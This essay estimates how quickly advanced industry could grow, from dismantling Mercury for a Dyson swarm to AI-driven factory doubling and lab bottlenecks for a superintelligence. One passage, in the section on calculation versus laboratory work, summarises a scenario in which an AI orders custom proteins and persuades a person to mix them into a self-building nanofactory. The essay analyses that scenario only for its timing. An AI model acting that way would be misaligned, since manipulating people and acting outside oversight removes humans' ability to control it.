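In *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960), the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that advanced civilisations might do this with material from a planet the size of Jupiter. He estimated that taking such a planet apart and rearranging it would use as much energy as the Sun puts out in 800 years. Later writers called the result a Dyson sphere, or a Dyson swarm if it consists of separate collectors in orbit.

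*IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres* (2008) describes a "bootstrap problem" in which the planet being dismantled receives only a tiny part of the Sun's output. Mercury, for example, receives about 1.7×10¹⁷ W of sunlight and has a gravitational binding energy of 1.8×10³⁰ J, so dismantling it with that sunlight alone, and with no losses, would take about 340,000 years.

### Dismantling Mercury

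The builders could avoid this wait by turning the first rock they mined into more collectors. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculated how quickly such a process could consume Mercury. They made five assumptions:

- The collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they receive as usable power on Mercury.
- The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels.
- A tenth of the power lifts material into space, and the rest goes into processing or is lost.
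- Turning the material into collectors and placing them in orbit takes five years.
- Half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors.

One square kilometre of collectors near Mercury receives about 9,000 MW of sunlight. A third of that reaches the planet as power, and a tenth of this power, 300 MW, is used to lift material. Lifting each kilogram takes 9 MJ, so 300 MW can lift about 33 kg a second. Half of the material becomes collectors weighing 3.9 kg per square metre, so five years of mining yields about 670 square kilometres of them.

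Six such rounds would multiply the original area by about 10¹⁷, more than enough to surround the Sun at Mercury's distance, which takes 4×10¹⁶ square kilometres. Six five-year rounds take 30 years, close to the 31 years and 85 days in Armstrong and Sandberg's fuller model. Most of the planet's mass would leave in the last four years.

With processing taking five years, the earlier formula for growth with a lag gives a doubling time of eight to nine months for the swarm. If processing took one year, the swarm would double in about ten weeks, and the whole project would take roughly a decade.

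Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to show that a civilisation could gather enough energy to send probes to other galaxies. They assumed that self-replicating machines and AI would become available within the next few millennia, so their 31-year figure excludes the time needed to develop them. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) praises their analysis as a striking example of working through the physics, and complains that few people ask how hard a Dyson sphere would be to build.

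### Heat on Mercury

The published plan includes no calculation of how hot Mercury would become. According to the blog post *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, if the Sun's whole output turned into heat on Mercury, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 °C to radiate it away. No known material stays solid much above 3,700 °C.

The table shows how long dismantling Mercury could take at lower surface temperatures. The middle column assumes, as the blog post does, that one joule turns into heat for every joule that lifts material. The last column assumes nine joules of heat for every joule of lifting, as would happen if all the power that Armstrong and Sandberg set aside for processing and losses heated the planet.

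| Surface temperature | Half the power becomes heat | Nine-tenths becomes heat |
|---|---|---|
| 730 °C | 14,000 years | 120,000 years |
| 1,730 °C | 850 years | 7,600 years |
| 2,730 °C | 170 years | 1,500 years |
| 3,730 °C | 53 years | 480 years |

Processing the material in orbit would keep much of this heat away from Mercury, so the last column is pessimistic. But rock melts at around 1,700 °C, which makes the two hottest rows hard to achieve with equipment on the ground. This is a serious objection to dismantling all of Mercury within decades. The Earth has the same problem on a larger scale. If half the power turned into heat, dismantling it at 3,730 °C would take over 1,000 years, even with the Sun's whole output available.

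Bradbury (1999), in *Planetary Dismantlement*, defended a claim that Mercury could be dismantled in 11 days. Eugene Leitl, a member of the same mailing list, had objected that the planet would get too hot. Bradbury answered that this depended on how efficiently machines could convert the incoming power, which he suggested sending by laser.

Lifting all of Mercury's material into space in 11 days would take about 1.9×10²⁴ W. At 3,730 °C, the planet could radiate only about 1.1×10²¹ W, so less than 0.06% of the power could turn into heat there without raising the temperature further. Today's best cells for receiving laser light waste about 30% of the light's energy.

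### Lighter swarms and smaller bodies

A swarm might need only a small part of Mercury. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026) estimates that a complete swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun would have a mass of at least about 2×10²⁰ kg, less than a thousandth of Mercury's mass. The pressure of sunlight would push collectors lighter than 0.8 grams per square metre out of orbit.

Removing a small fraction α of a planet's mass takes about (5/3) × α of the planet's gravitational binding energy. Lifting 2×10²⁰ kg off Mercury would take 1.8×10²⁷ joules. If half the power used became heat and the surface were kept at 730 °C, the job would take 14 years, compared with 14,000 years for the whole planet. This assumes that all the mined rock is suitable for making collectors, and that the collectors would be lighter than any built so far.

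Asteroids might be easier still. The asteroid belt contains about 2.4×10²¹ kg, more than ten times the minimum for a swarm. Asteroids have weak gravity and are far enough apart to radiate their heat separately. But they receive much less sunlight than Mercury.

The forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* estimates that building a swarm from asteroids would take 20 to 60 years. The estimate comes from an unpublished reworking of Armstrong and Sandberg's model, and its author calls it a subjective opinion. A commenter calculated that space industry doubling every month could grow from a million tonnes to the mass of Mercury in about four years, if heat were no obstacle.

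*Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) considers a much smaller swarm, built from material on Mars and only large enough to power the Earth. Building it would take about fifty years from the first launch. A complete swarm would also need constant steering, since *Ground to Dust* (2025) finds that collisions would gradually grind an unguided one to pieces.

### Smaller transformations

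Most changes that people might call transforming the Earth need far less energy than converting its rock. The table compares four such changes at two power levels, all the sunlight that reaches the Earth and the 20 TW that people use today.

| Change | Assumption | Energy | With all sunlight | At 20 TW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrounding the Earth with a layer of machines one micrometre thick | Density of diamond, 100 MJ/kg | 1.8×10²⁰ J | 17 minutes | 15 weeks |
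| Rebuilding every building, road and machine | 1.1×10¹⁵ kg at 3 MJ/kg | 3.3×10²¹ J | 5 hours | 5 years |
| Covering all land with Binder's solar film | 6,000 TW at 0.9 MJ per watt | 5.4×10²¹ J | 9 hours | 9 years |
| Replacing all living things with machines | 5×10¹⁵ kg at 100 MJ/kg | 5×10²³ J | 33 days | 800 years |

The energy estimate for the solar film includes its cables and storage but not the factories that make it. Covering all the land with film would take less than a millionth of the energy needed to convert the top kilometre of the Earth's crust. Rebuilding the world's cities would take about as much energy as people now use in five years, so a larger power supply could make the job much faster. If machines had already captured a large part of the available sunlight, the total energy needed would not by itself prevent any of the first three changes from happening within weeks.

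## The delay before fast doubling can begin

Machines using all the sunlight that reaches the Earth could rebuild every city in about five hours. But people today use only about 20 TW of power, and no existing factory can copy itself. Someone has to invent and build the first fast replicators, which may take longer than all the doubling that follows.

Suppose one gigawatt of Binder's solar film is already running and doubles every 16 days. It would take between 22 and 23 doublings, or about a year, to reach 6,000 TW, enough to cover all land. If developing and building the first gigawatt took five years, that delay would account for five-sixths of the total time.

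Industry could start with machines that engineers already know how to make and improve them as it grows, but this growth has to wait for factories and power stations to be built. Alternatively, researchers could try to design a very fast replicator directly, though they would have to wait for the results of experiments.

### AI managers and human workers

Forethought expects AI to automate office work before manual work, because office work is entirely digital and leaves more records for training AI. People would therefore do the physical work for a while, directed by AI. They might wear cameras and microphones so that AI systems could advise each worker in real time and coordinate large projects.

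Forethought estimates that better use of human workers could raise physical output about tenfold. Better guidance might double what each worker produces, since the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. Better management might triple the output of firms, and former office workers might double the manual workforce. Multiplying the three gives 12, which Forethought rounds down to 10.

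The factor for management is probably too high. It comes from studies in which a firm two standard deviations above the average is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average firm. By Binder's figures, a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more from its inputs than the average plant, which implies a factor of about 1.9 at two standard deviations. With that factor, the total gain would be seven- to eightfold. A reader of Forethought's note argued instead that the estimate is too low, because the best workers may be many times better than average.

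Materials and energy are a more serious problem. Producing ten times as many goods by present methods would take roughly ten times as much steel and electricity, and better management could save only part of that. Forethought expects the tenfold rise within a few years, but Binder finds that even a fully automated economy could not double its energy production in the first two years. A tenfold rise in the work people could do is therefore more believable than a tenfold rise in the goods they could make.

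The gain would also happen only once. A tenfold rise is slightly more than three doublings, which would take almost four years in an automated economy that doubles every 14 months.

### Too few machines to make machines

In the second part of his series, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2 Transition Dynamics*, Binder starts with a simple model of how an automated sector could outgrow the economy around it. The sector reinvests everything it makes, so its capital K grows at a rate g. The old economy, with annual output Y, also invests a share s of its output in the new sector every year:

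dK/dt = g × K + s × Y

If each dollar of annual output requires κ dollars of capital, the new sector matches the old one after a time

t = (1 ÷ g) × ln(1 + g × κ ÷ s)

The United States invests about 13% of its GDP in physical capital. With s = 0.13, g = 0.6 per year and κ = 3, total output doubles in 4.5 years. If investors put in only 0.1% of GDP, it doubles in 12.5 years. Binder gives figures of about five and twelve years. The wait is less than three times as long with less than a hundredth of the investment, because the new sector soon funds most of its own growth.

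Binder then models 71 American industries separately. A planner chooses which ones to expand, while households keep consuming as much as they do now. The table shows how long utilities, which are mainly electricity, take to grow if robots do all the work.

| Utilities output | Plants used as now | Plants staffed around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times today's | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
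| 8 times today's | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

Machinery and metals double within months because the economy makes little of them at first. Machinery has to double about four times to grow from 1% of present output to the 17% that the fastest growth requires. Machine tools are scarce at the start, and factories need them to make both robots and more machine tools. Electricity grows more slowly because it is already a large industry and each new power station needs a lot of equipment.

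Binder finds that taking apart existing buildings and equipment would save a few months at most, even if builders could reuse everything they took apart. Americans own roughly $50 trillion of fixed assets, but much of that is housing, and most of the rest makes things people still need.

Construction delays matter more. The next table gives the time for utilities to double when plants run around the clock.

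| Largest share of output invested | No construction lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years |
| 30% | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 6.7 years |

With half of output invested and a half-year lag, the second doubling takes only another 2.3 years, because the economy has shifted by then towards making machines. Investing more than about 70% makes almost no difference, since the factories that make capital goods can't expand any faster.

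Robots are not the main constraint. If each costs $30,000, the number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. In his later article, Binder expects that investors will at first outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. Prices of physical goods would rise, and factories might employ more people for a while.

Binder's model assumes that machines can do every job on the first day and that one planner directs all investment. Real investors would need time to notice the opportunity, and their first automated building projects would go slowly. But companies might already have built many robots and chip plants by the time full automation arrived, which would shorten the wait. Binder calls a few years of slow adoption a "rounding error" compared with the uncertainty about when human-level AI will arrive. That is reasonable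 for predicting a date, but a few years would be most of the delay if doubling itself takes days.

### From yearly doublings to daily ones

An experience curve describes how the cost of a product falls as its makers gain practice. In many industries, cost falls by about the same fraction each time total production doubles. Suppose cost halves after every d doublings, and the doubling time falls in proportion to cost. After total production has grown by a factor F, the doubling time is

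T = T₀ × F^(−1/d)

where T₀ is the doubling time at the start. Take T₀ as one year and d as 3, Forethought's figure for the whole economy. When production has grown eightfold, the doubling time is six months. At a thousandfold it is about five weeks, and at a billionfold about nine hours.

Forethought uses a billionfold increase because people have built fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots, and sunlight could power about 10¹⁴ of them. There would be enough power for that many if robots could use 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth and each needed 100 watts, like a human body. The table shows how much the result depends on d. The time to reach weekly doublings assumes that the doubling time shrinks slightly after each doubling.

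| Doublings needed to halve cost | Doubling time after billionfold growth | Time to reach weekly doublings | Growth in robots by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 seconds | 2 years | 52 times |
| 3 | 9 hours | 4.8 years | 140,000 times |
| 5 | 6 days | 7.6 years | 380 million times |
| 10 | 46 days | Not within the energy limit | – |

Historical figures span this whole range. Hardware industries needed between 1 and 2.5 doublings to halve their costs, and energy industries needed between 2 and 10. An investment firm gives a figure of 1 for robots but doesn't provide its raw data. That figure implies that the number of robots would eventually double in a thirtieth of a second, so the curve must flatten long before doubling gets that fast.

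The calculation also counts only humanoid robots, which are so rare that their number can double about 30 times. Davidson and Hadshar warn that factories, machines and infrastructure might improve more slowly and hold back the rest. These industries also have less room to grow, since total energy use can double only about eight times before solar film covers all land. If steelmaking and electricity also had about eight doublings left, their doubling time would fall from one year to eight weeks if d were 3, or to four months if d were 5. On this evidence, practice alone might bring heavy industry's doubling time down to weeks or months, but probably not to hours, whereas Binder's 16-day solar system depends on a new design.

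Another reader thought a superintelligence would improve faster with each doubling because it would need less practice. Forethought replied that learning ten times as much from each robot would give a one-time gain, and costs would then fall along the same curve as before. Industry might reach monthly doublings with 10 billion robots instead of 100 billion. If d is 3, the gain would cut the doubling time at any given number of robots by a factor of about 2.2.

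The reader asked whether ten-year-olds making robots would likewise face only a single penalty. Forethought answered that the children might never improve on a hugely expensive design, or might not make working robots at all. The reader added that modern engineers can build a rope bridge correctly the first time, while people who don't know physics might need a thousand failed attempts. Forethought accepted that a superintelligence might make a much larger leap, and that experience curves probably flatten near the limits of a technology until researchers find a new approach.

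### What remains when thinking takes no time

Yudkowsky and Soares expect such research to go quickly. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, they estimate that a superintelligence could think at least 10,000 times faster than people. They regard advanced nanotechnology as mostly a problem of thinking and do not expect the testing to take very long.

They discuss the objection in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another page of the online supplement to their book. Suppose a shopping trip takes three hours, two of them on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but choosing the groceries still takes an hour. The whole trip is only 2.5 times faster. In general, if a fraction p of a job becomes k times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

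1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ k)

An experiment involves thinking about what to test, making the sample or device, waiting for it to grow or react, and measuring the result. The table uses invented but plausible times for one round of laboratory work. In the last column, robots make and measure things four times as fast, roughly the speedup a laboratory would get from running around the clock instead of 40 hours a week.

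| Step | People | Thinking 10,000 times faster | Robots as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 10 days | 86 seconds | 86 seconds |
| Making | 6 days | 6 days | 1.5 days |
| Waiting | 2 days | 2 days | 2 days |
| Measuring | 2 days | 2 days | 0.5 days |
| One round | 20 days | 10 days | 4 days |
| Fifty rounds | 2.7 years | 1.4 years | 6.6 months |

Thinking 10,000 times faster only halves the project's duration. Even infinitely fast thinking would save less than two more minutes per round. The remaining time depends on how long each round takes and how many rounds the project needs.

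Yudkowsky and Soares argue that better thinking also reduces the number of rounds of experiments. A superintelligence might find the answer in old data, replace a slow test with a faster one, or design a device that works whichever of its guesses is right. It might also build tools that run experiments without waiting for people, such as a bacterium that makes many different drugs at once or one that responds to radio signals.

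Running tests in parallel could save the most time. Suppose a design depends on 50 yes-or-no questions and the answers affect one another. Testing one question per round would take 50 rounds. A laboratory that could make 1,024 versions at once could try every combination of answers to ten questions in each round and finish in five rounds. At four days a round, the project would take 20 days instead of 200. But this works only if the researchers know the questions in advance, and each fault they didn't anticipate would mean another round.

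Yudkowsky and Soares point to the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early and $300 million under its $3 billion budget. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using better methods and equipment. This is good evidence that researchers can remove bottlenecks once they find them. But the project still took 13 years, and the fast methods came near the end.

The example of space probes is weaker. Engineers do get probes right the first time because they can rarely repair them, but they spend years testing the parts on Earth first.

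Einstein's general relativity is a better example of theory getting ahead of experiment. It explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had already measured, so careful physicists had good reason to believe it before the eclipse observations of 1919. Yudkowsky and Soares put the wait for that test at eight years, although Einstein completed the theory only in late 1915. A superintelligence could also reach well-supported theories before new experiments wherever people have already made the decisive measurements, but nobody has made them for most of the reactions a molecular factory would need.

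### Calculation in place of laboratory work

*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* argues that nobody could design a new kind of self-replicating nanomachine without many physical experiments. An experienced engineer can often design a circuit board that works the first time, because the chips on it behave in well-known ways. Nanomachines have no such standard parts. The physics that governs them is known, but solving the equations exactly for a large machine would take far too much computing.

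Computing time rises steeply with the number of atoms. With one of the most accurate standard methods in chemistry, it grows roughly as the seventh power of a molecule's size, so a molecule twice as large takes about 128 times as long. If 20 atoms took an hour, 2,000 would take 11 billion years on the same computer. With a common but less accurate method, the time grows as the third power. If 20 atoms again took an hour, 2,000 would take 114 years, or about an hour if a million computers could share the work perfectly.

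Simulating movement adds to the computation. Simulations that follow individual atoms usually advance about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second) at a time. One placement by Drexler's arm would last a millionth of a second, so simulating it would take a billion steps.

Methods that need less computation can give wrong answers. For example, simulations of the tool for placing carbon on diamond gave conflicting results. When even the best feasible calculation is uncertain, only experiments can settle such disagreements.

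Commenters on the post raised good objections. Designers need the slowest calculations only for small building blocks, and can then treat each block as a unit, as chip designers do with transistors. They can check a fast method against a slower, more accurate one. They can also choose stiff parts with wide safety margins, so small errors don't matter. Chemists already have approximations that treat distant atoms more simply and greatly reduce the computing time. A superintelligence could probably improve on all of these methods, so the 11 billion years is a poor guide to what it would need.

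Yudkowsky replied to the post with the example of protein folding. In 2008, people told him that even a superintelligence could not predict how a protein folds into its working shape. AlphaFold 2, an AI system far below human intelligence in most respects, later learned to predict this for a wide range of proteins. One commenter answered that its predictions remain unreliable for some parts of proteins, and that predicting how a protein folds is easier than predicting how proteins interact.

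AlphaFold is strong evidence that AI can solve problems that look too complex to compute. But it learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over about five decades. Researchers have no similar archive for machines that build with single atoms. The Ottawa team's published experiments include only a few hundred attempts to place carbon. A superintelligence might need far less data than AlphaFold did, but someone would still have to collect it.

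*Contra EY* quotes a scenario by Yudkowsky in which an AI avoids most of this work. The AI emails a DNA sequence to a company that ships back proteins, and persuades someone to mix them in a beaker. The proteins form a simple nanofactory, which builds better machines. If everything worked the first time, the wait might be only a few weeks for manufacture and delivery.

That would require a long run of successes. If the plan had 20 new steps and each had a 90% chance of working, the whole plan would have a 12% chance. For the plan to have an even chance, each step would need about a 97% chance. Backup designs would improve the odds, and an AI that could order new proteins after a failure would get more attempts. But ten rounds at two weeks each would take almost five months. Nobody knows how many rounds a superintelligence would need, so neither side can show whether this stage would last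 weeks or years.

### Waits that can be shortened

Some waits come from habit or queues, and others come from chemistry, heat or growth. The table gives five examples.

| Wait | Time now | How to shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery of made-to-order DNA | Days to weeks | Make it on site |
| Opening a mine | More than 14 years | Use robots to explore and build, and skip permits |
| Growing a visible bacterial colony from one cell | About 8 hours | Use a faster species, or detect fewer cells |
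| Heating a new furnace lining | 1 to 2 weeks | Use thinner bricks |
| Testing whether a panel lasts a year | 1 year | Test it at a higher temperature |

The figure for mines comes from a reader of Forethought, who cited averages of over ten years for exploration and feasibility studies, 1.8 years for planning and permits, and 2.6 years for construction. Much of that time is due to caution and a shortage of workers, so an automated industry might save most of it, but robots would still have to drill to find out what is in the ground.

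The bacterial colony needs about 23 doublings before it is visible. Thinking faster can't speed up the cells, but switching to the faster-growing *Vibrio natriegens* would cut the wait from eight hours to about four. The time heat takes to soak through brick increases with the square of the thickness, so a lining half as thick could warm up in a quarter of the time, but it would lose more heat afterwards.

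Engineers often speed up durability tests with heat. As a rough rule, many chemical reactions double in speed for every 10 °C of warming, so a test at 40 °C above normal would produce a year of ageing in 23 days. But a panel might fail the hot test for reasons that never arise outdoors, or pass it and later tear in a storm.

Skipping the test and letting the first products reveal any faults would be risky for an industry that doubles every 16 days. If a fault appeared only after 100 days, there would by then be about 76 times as many panels, and nearly all of them might have the same fault.

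### Robots and laboratories in 2026

Making and measuring things faster depends on machines that can handle unfamiliar objects. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced its newest model for controlling robots (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). The Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技 describes a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany (*DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). Humanoid robots picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed. One AI model kept track of the job while another moved the arms and hands. The robots succeeded 96% of the time, but Google DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts they made or how fast they worked.

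If the 96% applies to each part, a robot would fill a container of 20 parts without a mistake only 44% of the time. Failures the robot notices cause little delay, because retrying adds only about 4% to the number of attempts. Failures it misses are worse, since they can stop the line or end up in a finished machine. A self-copying factory would face the same problem at every stage of production.

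The robots are also better at some tasks than others. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (智东西, 2026) reports that Google's new model closes a toolbox 93% of the time, takes down a hanging cup and puts it on a table 75% of the time, and sweeps rubbish into a dustpan 52% of the time. The previous model never succeeded at closing the toolbox or sweeping. Across more than 200 tasks, the new model worked 20% to 30% faster.

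Binder notes that general-purpose language models already run robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs. Other systems, trained on recordings of people operating machines by remote control, can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. These examples suggest that robots could soon take over many simple factory jobs, but robots are still far from doing all the work Binder's model assumes.

Laboratory robots have worked quickly for longer, but on narrower tasks. In 2020, Andrew Cooper's group at the University of Liverpool reported that a mobile robot had run 688 chemistry experiments in eight days. It used earlier results to choose new mixtures, and found one about six times as active as the first. People had chosen the problem and set up the equipment.

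Fast automated experiments can also produce results that no one has checked properly. In 2023, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that an automated laboratory had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Other chemists reanalysed the measurements and argued that it had made no new materials, partly because the software had misread the X-ray patterns used to identify them. The robots had mixed and heated the powders quickly, but people took months to work out what the robots had made.
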